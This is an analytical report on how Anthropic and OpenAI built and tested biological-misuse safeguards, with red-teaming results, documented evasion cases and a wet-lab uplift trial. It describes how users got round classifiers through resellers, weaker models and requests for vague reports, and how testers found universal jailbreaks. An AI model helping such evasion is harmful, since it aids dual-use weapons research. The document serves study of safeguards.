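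Exam questions of this kind are a small part of what people ask Claude. Anthropic says it had cut false refusals significantly by the time of the release and expected them to affect only a narrow range of conversations. But a filter that rarely affects the average user may still interfere with a virologist's work every day. An overall refusal rate would not reveal this problem, but a specialist could find it by collecting blocked questions from working laboratories.

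Every exchange now passes through additional models, which costs money and can slow the answer. Anthropic described the added processing as "moderate" but gave no figure. Its use of smaller classifiers on Opus 4 suggests that the cost mattered, although the company does not say how much protection it gave up to reduce it.

### Wider restrictions in 2026

In September 2025, the live classifiers protected only the Opus 4 family and were meant to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic can no longer say this of its current models, which can assist with many complex scientific tasks. Recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, therefore have stronger safeguards that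 restrict a wide range of dual-use biology.

This is a considerable change from the narrow filter of May 2025. The argument that an attacker needs months of patient coaching is much weaker once the threat model includes skilled scientists. The filter then has to cover more of what legitimate scientists do, so exemptions for vetted users matter more.

Anthropic published the report on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It describes five cases in which people got around the company's country restrictions and used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence from its own platform. Two of the cases involved reseller services with many customers, so the number of cases is not the number of people involved. Anthropic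 withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm.

The investigation of one reseller began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the proposed research, which could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, although similar research could also lead to better vaccines. Anthropic found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists and banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform later used other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse, so its customers could still get answers.

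In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu and how it adapts to mammals. The classifiers on the stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis, planning and writing. The filter seems to have worked as its designers hoped, since it kept the researcher from using the best models for the project, though it did not stop the project itself.

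The other three cases showed the limits of filtering. A customer of the second reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the classifiers let the work through. Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins, giving largely medical reasons. One asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about what the substances were. The classifiers did not interfere much with either researcher's work, because Anthropic had not designed them to cover this kind of research.

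These cases give mixed support to what the specialists said in 2025. The bird flu researcher came back for help over many weeks, as the specialists had predicted. The poxvirus application took an hour, but the customer was apparently a trained scientist, and writing a grant application is far from making a weapon. None of the five cases involved a novice, the kind of user Anthropic had built its safeguards around.

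Anthropic wrote that its test results provide evidence of its models' capability, but CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had said this about the cases. Anthropic's claim about the cases was that researchers linked to states of concern routinely evade its controls to do dual-use work, and it explicitly did not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

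Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot infer a user's intent from highly technical questions, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. But vetting would not have been simple in these cases either, because they involved working scientists, some at credible institutions, with plausible medical or scientific aims. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service, a rule it could enforce without deciding whether their research was dangerous.

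## ChatGPT agent: experts at every stage of OpenAI's safeguards

Two months after Anthropic put its new protections on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI made a similar decision on similarly uncertain evidence. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out long research tasks with little supervision. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, the level in its framework that concerns help to novices, but acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level.

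In June, OpenAI had warned that it expected its next models to reach High, and wrote that it had consulted outside experts "at every stage" of its preparations. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that neither 99% accuracy nor one error in 100,000 would be enough for the safeguards, and that the company needed "near perfection".

### Why OpenAI chose High

OpenAI's own tests gave mixed results. On a set of faulty laboratory protocols, a version of the model without refusals scored higher than earlier models but lower than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than earlier models. High scores were also harder to interpret because the model could search the web for answers it was meant to work out.

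Specialists who used the model themselves saw a clearer change. Eight people from SecureBio found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better at tasks that required combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison was bound to make o3 look weak. The product also seems to have changed during testing. It began to answer after one short step of reasoning, and its scores on some other questions fell below o3's.

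OpenAI also invited seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already had laboratory experience and judgement. A beginner would still lack practical skill, and some of the model's mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. Among novices, they worried most about someone with resources who was willing to persist.

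These findings did not show that the model had reached High, because the experts expected people other than novices to benefit most. OpenAI instead argued that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements can cross the threshold even if no single one looks important. This reasoning avoids the ratcheting that McCaslin and colleagues describe, but it does not identify which improvement crosses the threshold. The recommendation came from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, so employees made the decision using evidence from outside specialists. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

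### A route to harm between the two thresholds

OpenAI built its threat model with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, and a wider group of reviewers, including SecureBio staff, commented on it. The threat model described how different kinds of attacker might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus, and where each would turn to an AI model for help. OpenAI classed a step as critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, several kinds of attacker would face it, and AI could play a central part in completing it. Safeguards at such a step are more useful than safeguards elsewhere because they lower many attackers' chances of success at once.

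The specialists' most visible contribution was to identify a scenario that OpenAI's thresholds had left out. The High threshold covers novices with known threats, and the Critical threshold mainly covers experts with novel ones. During the threat modelling, the specialists pointed out that a model could also help trained people make and use known threats. OpenAI says it added safeguards against this before the launch. This is one of the few public cases in which specialists persuaded a developer to guard against something its written policy did not cover.

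OpenAI also concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, so it concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion that spring. SecureBio advised both companies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had consulted entirely different people. OpenAI's design, like Anthropic's, gives less assurance against trained attackers, such as those in the scenario the experts added.

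Other biologists, with master's degrees or doctorates, helped create and check the evaluation data. Biology experts also labelled the hard examples that OpenAI used to test its main filter, and compared their labels to make them consistent. Some of these examples were borderline cases on which two competent biologists could well disagree.

### What the public may ask

OpenAI used the threat model to classify biological content. Nikki Teran, a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, compares the classification to a traffic light in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Red covers weapons help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, which the model should always refuse. Green covers general scientific explanations, which the model can usually give. Yellow covers detailed help with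 designing, altering or growing organisms that can reproduce, whether for a vaccine or a weapon.

For yellow questions, the model may explain the science but should not give practical instructions or troubleshoot lab work. For example, it can explain to a member of the public how a weakened virus trains the immune system, but it should give only an overview if asked for a procedure to produce that virus, even for a vaccine.

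Withholding the details works well against novices but less well in the scenario the specialists added, because a trained attacker may be able to fill them in. OpenAI's definition of yellow content partly addresses this by covering any help that gives meaningful uplift, but someone then has to judge what uplift is meaningful for a person with a doctorate.

### Testers who can attack and testers who can judge

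OpenAI needed people to try to defeat these safeguards, but few could both get around a model's refusals and judge whether its biology was correct. A skilled attacker who doesn't know biology may extract a confident answer that would fail at the first step and report it as a serious failure of the filter. A virologist would notice the mistake but might give up after two refusals and conclude that a weak filter is strong.

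For its most sophisticated exercises, OpenAI paired testers who could get the model to answer with biologists who could judge whether the answer was right, what was missing and what an attacker would ask next. Anticipating the next question matters a good deal if the main danger is an attacker who keeps coming back. But a pair's verdict still depends on one biologist's judgement, and a biologist who knows how to grow a virus may not know what a weapon requires. The system card doesn't report separate results for the paired teams, so outsiders can't tell whether they found more than the same people would have found working separately.

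It does describe two other ways around the problem. OpenAI recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety who had taken part in its earlier red-teaming exercises, so they had some skill in both biology and red-teaming. OpenAI also gave government testers biological questions, so they could concentrate on getting the model to answer. This makes good use of security specialists, but prepared questions can only test whether the safeguards block known dangers.

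The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, found the most serious weaknesses. Over four rounds of testing, it identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had given the institute its policy text and its monitors' internal reasoning. A real attacker would have had neither, which would have made the seven attacks harder to find. OpenAI says it fixed all seven and would send the institute the updated system for more testing. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the model and found three partial weaknesses, each of which let an attacker past some layers of protection but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, but considered the model more resistant than others it had tested in a comparable way.

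The 16 specialists sent in 179 submissions, each containing one or more conversations. They considered 110 submissions unsafe and the other 69 safe but worth a second look. In 25 of those 69, the model seemed needlessly cautious. Only 16 of the 179 exceeded OpenAI's threshold for biological risk. Before the release, the company either fixed the cause or decided after review that its rules allowed the content.

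So at least 94 submissions that a specialist had called unsafe fell below OpenAI's threshold. The specialists may have been too quick to report problems, which is what a company should want from red teamers, or the threshold may have been too high. OpenAI does not explain the difference. It acknowledges that its policy may conflict with expert assessments because experts do not fully agree on dual-use technology. It considers the remaining risk acceptable because its policy tends towards refusing too much. That is a fair answer for the policy as a whole, but it does not settle the 94 cases, in which a specialist thought the model had refused too little.

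### How near to perfection

OpenAI published enough figures for a rough comparison with Heidecke's standard of one in 100,000. On difficult prompts from specialist red teamers, the model gave a safe response 87.9% of the time. A second model that checks its answers caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in another difficult test. If the two failed independently, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both (0.121 × 0.162 ≈ 0.02), which is far above the standard. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because OpenAI chose the hardest examples it could find. But the two layers may well fail on the same questions, which would make the combined rate higher.

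OpenAI therefore also relies on identifying users who try to misuse the model, through automated systems and human reviewers who include experts on biological threats. It tested this process on two days of red-team activity. The process put every active tester in the queue for high-risk review, and OpenAI's staff banned them all. This is encouraging, although testers who attack a filter all day are much easier to notice than someone who asks one careful question a week.

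A trial with novices tested the whole ChatGPT agent product, including its safeguards. Contractors with backgrounds in technical fields other than biology took two 60-minute quizzes about known biological agents, one with only ordinary web searches and the other with both web searches and ChatGPT agent. For one biological agent, participants averaged 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

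OpenAI tested whether the model's benefit was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. Unlike most high p-values, these are informative, because the opposite test, of whether the benefit was smaller than 0.6, would have given about 0.05 and 0.01. The quizzes are decent evidence against a large benefit, though a moderate one remains possible.

OpenAI also used this result to address a different concern, that someone might collect harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combine them. An hour-long quiz provides little evidence about that risk because, by OpenAI's own account, a real attacker would work for weeks or months.

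### The cost to biologists

The dual-use rule most restricts people who do practical work. OpenAI's definition of yellow content explicitly includes work on vaccines and medicines, so someone developing a vaccine may find that the public model helps with theory but is vague about the experiment. The checking model also flags safe content, which made up about 35% of what it flagged in the difficult test. OpenAI accepted this because it preferred blocking some safe answers to missing dangerous ones.

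Later models seem to refuse few harmless questions, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.6 Sol. But refusal rates don't measure the rule's main drawback, which is that the model deliberately withholds useful details.

OpenAI's remedy is trusted access, a programme it said in July 2025 that it was building. Vetted customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, while requests for help with weapons would stay blocked. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, on these terms. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists what an organisation must show: legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper oversight and controls against misuse, and a secure system that only approved staff can use. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

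These conditions suit large companies better than small university groups, and they don't help a student working alone, although the seven experts had named graduate students among those ChatGPT agent would help most. The programme also began with business customers in the United States, but in September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) again included trust-based access among the safeguards for a newer version of the model.

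Under trusted access, a reviewer no longer has to guess the purpose of each request, but has to be confident that an organisation will control its own staff and protect its accounts. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that the safety of trusted access would depend partly on the participants' security. Vetting matters all the more because approved users tend to be highly trained, like the attackers in the scenario that the specialists had added. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI keeps the right to narrow or withdraw access. It also excludes dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly work that could make a pathogen more harmful. OpenAI takes its definition of this research from a US executive order, so it did not have to choose between its advisers' opinions on that boundary.

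### From the summit to Rosalind Biodefense

In July 2025 OpenAI also hosted a biodefense summit for government researchers and non-profit groups. It had said the meeting would cover dual-use risks and how its models could speed up research. According to Teran, the participants discussed uses of the models in biodefense, with "some exploration" of ways to reduce dual-use risks. That wording suggests that defensive uses took up most of the meeting. If so, the summit was more an early step towards supplying the technology to defenders than a consultation about safeguards.

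OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed similarly. In 2025 the company described a joint study of how AI might be used in hands-on lab work, which is directly relevant to uplift. By 2026 the two were also exploring how models could help design proteins and catalysts.

The largest of these efforts is Rosalind Biodefense, which OpenAI announced on 29 May 2026 in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. The company pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind in tools for detecting, preventing or responding to outbreaks. The programme is open to qualified applicants from any country, including academic groups and small companies, so it reaches some people whom the commercial terms exclude. OpenAI's application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, includes questions about responsible use, biosecurity, and security and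 access controls.

A separate track gives access to selected US government bodies and allied partners. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, reports that OpenAI briefed the White House and several federal agencies on the plan. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using AI to help design and test treatments for new biological threats, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is working on faster vaccines, including one for the Ebola outbreak then under way in central Africa. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* adds that two other partners, Fourth Eon and SecureDNA, are using the model for DNA screening. Because this screening takes place outside AI companies, their work could strengthen a safeguard that also applies to people who use a competitor's model. Most of these projects were still plans or early trials when OpenAI announced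 them, so their benefits are harder to assess than the restrictions they are meant to balance.

### Praise and criticism

Teran called OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent an industry-leading example and praised the company for acting before it had proof, publishing a detailed system card and letting outsiders test the model. Teran was less certain about how well the safeguards would work in practice, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how quickly it could detect a malicious user. Teran writes that OpenAI looked for long patterns of misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question, but according to the system card, OpenAI tried to do both, with automatic checks on every conversation.

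The blog AI Lab Watch was more critical. Its post *ChatGPT Agent* observes that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. If so, the new classification reflected OpenAI's view of the trend as much as any new capability. The post also points out that OpenAI's case for a model's safety depended on its safeguards for the first time. Outsiders therefore had much more reason to want to check them. According to the post, OpenAI did not say whether it had met its own High standard for security, and the standard is so vague that nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it.

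This criticism is strongest for protection against model theft, which outsiders had no published way to test. It is weaker for the safeguards against misuse, because the UK institute and FAR.AI attacked those and OpenAI published a summary of what they found. But OpenAI chose the testers, decided when a problem was fixed, and kept its full safeguards report private.

Other critics object that all of this was voluntary. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes the newsletter Transformer's claim that humanity is "relying on the good graces of AI companies". More than a year later, Panjabi still argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards were not enough and that clear triggers for action were needed before a crisis. Both sides can cite OpenAI's decision in July 2025, since the company acted without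 being forced to, but on a judgement that could equally have gone the other way.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI also treated later models as High in biology, beginning with GPT-5 in August 2025. By the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had automated much of the attacking side of red teaming. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models that write jailbreak prompts, including some about biological risks, and adapt them over several turns. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style. OpenAI reports high refusal rates even without the separate classifiers that protect the public product. Automation eases the shortage of people who can defeat safeguards, but someone who knows biology still has to define which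 answers count as dangerous.

OpenAI also made the dual-use rule more flexible by training Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This spares most biologists the stricter treatment, but a scientist whom OpenAI flags by mistake may lose help with ordinary work.

Specialists' role in testing also changed. Because models can now search the web, OpenAI needs questions whose answers are not online. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model had to estimate whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) also describes a test in which an outside company, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone.

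SecureBio tested the same model before its release and found a gap in its safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the testers received several versions, including one with OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, unlike GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused these requests, so testing only those versions would have missed the problem.

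## A laboratory trial and the experts who predicted its result

Anthropic's planning trials for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's quizzes for ChatGPT agent measured what people could write or answer with a model's help, not whether they could then do the laboratory work. Until 2026, the public evidence on that came from a few very small experiments. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) describes a pilot with no more than ten participants, all staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done biological lab work. They were given a harmless exercise with bacteria, and the pilot compared those who had a reasoning model with those who had only the internet.

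In February 2026 Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, published the results of a much larger trial with 153 novices. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped pay for it, so it is probably the laboratory study the Forum had described in the account of its grants.

Specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security sat on the trial's advisory board. They advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board but no authority over the design. Staff from six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also helped with the design and operations. The industry was closely involved, but Active Site registered its main measure before the trial began, which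 left little room to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site recruited people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. Their limited laboratory experience and some familiarity with science make them a fair match for the people with basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds.

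All participants first had four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the second group. The models ran without their safety classifiers. In June 2025 they included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the first group also got GPT-5 when OpenAI released it in August.

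Participants came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but could not post questions or ask anyone for help.

The five tasks were proxies for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own, and measure an amount of RNA. Active Site designed the tasks so that together they did not form a complete, usable process. It treated the cell, DNA and virus tasks as the core of the process, and its main measure was the share of participants who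 completed all three. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

### Nine people out of 153

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
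|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on every task except assembling DNA, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and people with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%, p = 0.025).

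Active Site did not correct for testing several tasks, because it considered each one a distinct skill. With the Bonferroni correction that OpenAI applied to its GPT-4 trial, the significance cut-off for four tasks would be 0.0125, and neither result would meet it. The finding on cell growth is still the best evidence in the trial that the models helped, since the results for speed and number of attempts also suggest a benefit.

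Active Site also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and people with models were ahead at 21 of them. An early lead carries forward, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be. It still suggests that models helped people get started.

### Why a moderate effect remains possible

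So few people completed the core tasks that chance could easily have reversed the order of the two groups. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8%. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

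Active Site's pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, and it recruited enough people to detect a gap of that size. The tasks proved much harder than the pilots and the experts it consulted had suggested. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

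The results for individual tasks show that the main result depends heavily on which group a handful of capable people happened to join. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, about 1.2% of the internet-only group and 2.0% of the group with models would have completed all three. The actual rates were much higher, partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task, and probably also because the same people succeeded at all three tasks.

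To get more out of the data, Active Site combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that starts with a rough range of plausible effects and updates it with the results. The model allowed for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. Active Site estimated that access to language models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. The probability that access helps at all was 85.5%.

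The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial does not show that the models helped. It also includes 2, so the trial does not rule out a doubling, though it makes a tripling unlikely. Active Site chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat the 1.42 as a rough guide.

A moderate gain could matter a good deal if it applied at every stage of an attack. In the stage-by-stage formula, a 1.4-fold gain at each stage multiplies to about 2.7-fold over three stages and about 7.5-fold over six. But the same Bayesian model estimated a gain of only 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35) for the three core tasks together, perhaps because the AI models helped so little with assembling DNA.

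The trial may also have underestimated how much the models could help a determined person. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture may be the quickest way to explain a failed experiment. But people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have changed the result.

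### What the forecasters expected

While Active Site was running the trial, it asked the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, to find out what specialists expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. None of them had seen the trial's results when they answered.

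The median forecast across all 77 people was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of about 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts were in between.

The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do, with or without AI, rather than exaggerating how much AI would help. Their two medians imply that models would make success about 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, though a ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individuals thought. The virologists' overestimate is surprising because they know how often experiments fail, but someone who has done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how long it took to learn.

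The groups were small, so a few unusual answers could have moved the medians, particularly among the 17 virologists. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists' forecasts with everyone else's, the p-value was 0.065 for forecasts about people with models and 0.179 for forecasts about people without them. The superforecasters' advantage over the two expert groups combined was even less certain, with p-values of 0.239 and 0.727.

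Parry and colleagues also used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the actual answers to see how often a pattern recurred. The order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, which seems generous when it may have changed in nearly a quarter of the samples. They are more careful about the broader lesson, saying that one noisy result cannot establish whether forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the field.

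The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, after learning the result of the trial, 65 of the 77 respondents took a second survey. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

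That is a modest change for people who had mostly been wrong about the trial, but it was probably reasonable, because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and AI help to novices can affect only part of the total risk. When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median risk estimate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. It rose to 1.3% if half of the group with models succeeded.

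Respondents' views on the risk were also much closer together in the second survey. Learning the trial's result would have ruled out some of the more extreme expectations about novices. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, and people often move towards a group's average whether or not it is right. Twelve people had dropped out, which could have narrowed the range without anyone changing their mind. The closer agreement is therefore weak evidence that the new estimates are more accurate.

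The respondents expected little change in the near future. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030.

### An earlier survey that events overtook

Experts had made the opposite mistake about exams. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the same institute asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%. The institute then described 13 capabilities that AI models might gain and asked how each would change the estimate.

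One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert thought the annual risk would be 1.5%, five times as high, if models could do that by early 2026. Experts forecast similar increases for several other capabilities. Most respondents expected models to reach these levels between 2030 and 2040, and most expected the virology result after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already matched the top team. Models probably also had a second capability by then, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats.

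Taken literally, the first survey's results implied that the risk was 1.5% once o3 had passed that mark. Yet in the later survey, conducted after that, the median was again 0.3%, and it later fell further. The two surveys had different panels, and the later one used a broader definition of a large outbreak, so the difference between their results doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Some respondents may not have known the exam result, and others may have taken into account the safeguards that developers added in 2025. Still, the experts in the first survey may have treated a high exam score as a sign of wider abilities that models turned out not to have.

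A developer that asks experts what a future capability would mean should therefore ask them again when the capability arrives, because they may know much more by then about what it does and doesn't include.

The earlier survey was more encouraging about safeguards. Experts estimated that the annual risk would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. They lowered this to 0.4% if two protections were in place. The first was a requirement that the most advanced models be closed, so that nobody could download them, and have measures to prevent jailbreaking. The second was a legal requirement in major economies for DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts thought that together these would remove about nine tenths of the risk added by AI.

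No test could have produced that estimate, and it is perhaps the experts' most useful contribution. It suggests they thought even very capable models could be managed, but it assumes working safeguards and rules that apply across major economies. In 2025, developers could introduce filters on their own, but they could not make screening compulsory or stop other companies from publishing downloadable models.

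### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who have worked in laboratories disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Some think it provides substantial protection because much of the skill cannot be put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people get from hands-on mentoring, not from reading. For example, a supervisor can look at a trainee's dish and see that the culture is dying, while a chatbot can explain what a healthy culture looks like.

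Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a dangerous virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for the best. The history of state weapons programmes also supports the sceptics. Programmes with large budgets and trained staff often achieved much less than their sponsors wanted, because living organisms are sensitive to handling and the relevant experience was hard to acquire or pass on.

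The Active Site trial gives the sceptics further evidence. Participants had a working laboratory, all the supplies they needed and 156 hours. One group also had some of the best models available, with the filters off, and about 95% of that group still failed to complete the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, as one would expect if people learn this work by watching it. By the eighth week, participants with models thought them less useful than they had in the second week, while those without models had become more confident that a model would have helped them.

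A real attacker would face a harder task than the participants did. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* acknowledges that the trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the steps into a single process. The virus was also easier to produce than many others.

Scientists at SecureBio disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They object that "tacit knowledge" is a label for any know-how that an experiment requires, and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the difficulty of the most delicate procedures is irrelevant, and a security policy that relies on inexperience depends on an obstacle many students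 overcome.

The trial supports them too. Growing human cells was thought to be difficult for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the cells' health by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it with neither a mentor nor AI. Five of the 76 people in that group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks. Most did not, but security officials also have to worry about unusually capable novices.

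The best argument that the barrier is falling came in November 2026, when *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined why participants had failed. It reports work by SecureBio and RAND on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, a problem that can be solved entirely on a computer.

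Only 12 of the 60 people with models who requested supplies completed the task. The original coding made poor manual technique look like the main problem because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the correct supplies, even though many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four had used the wrong method. Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original coding implied.

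Many of these mistakes came from the models. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential errors and handle badly worded questions much better.

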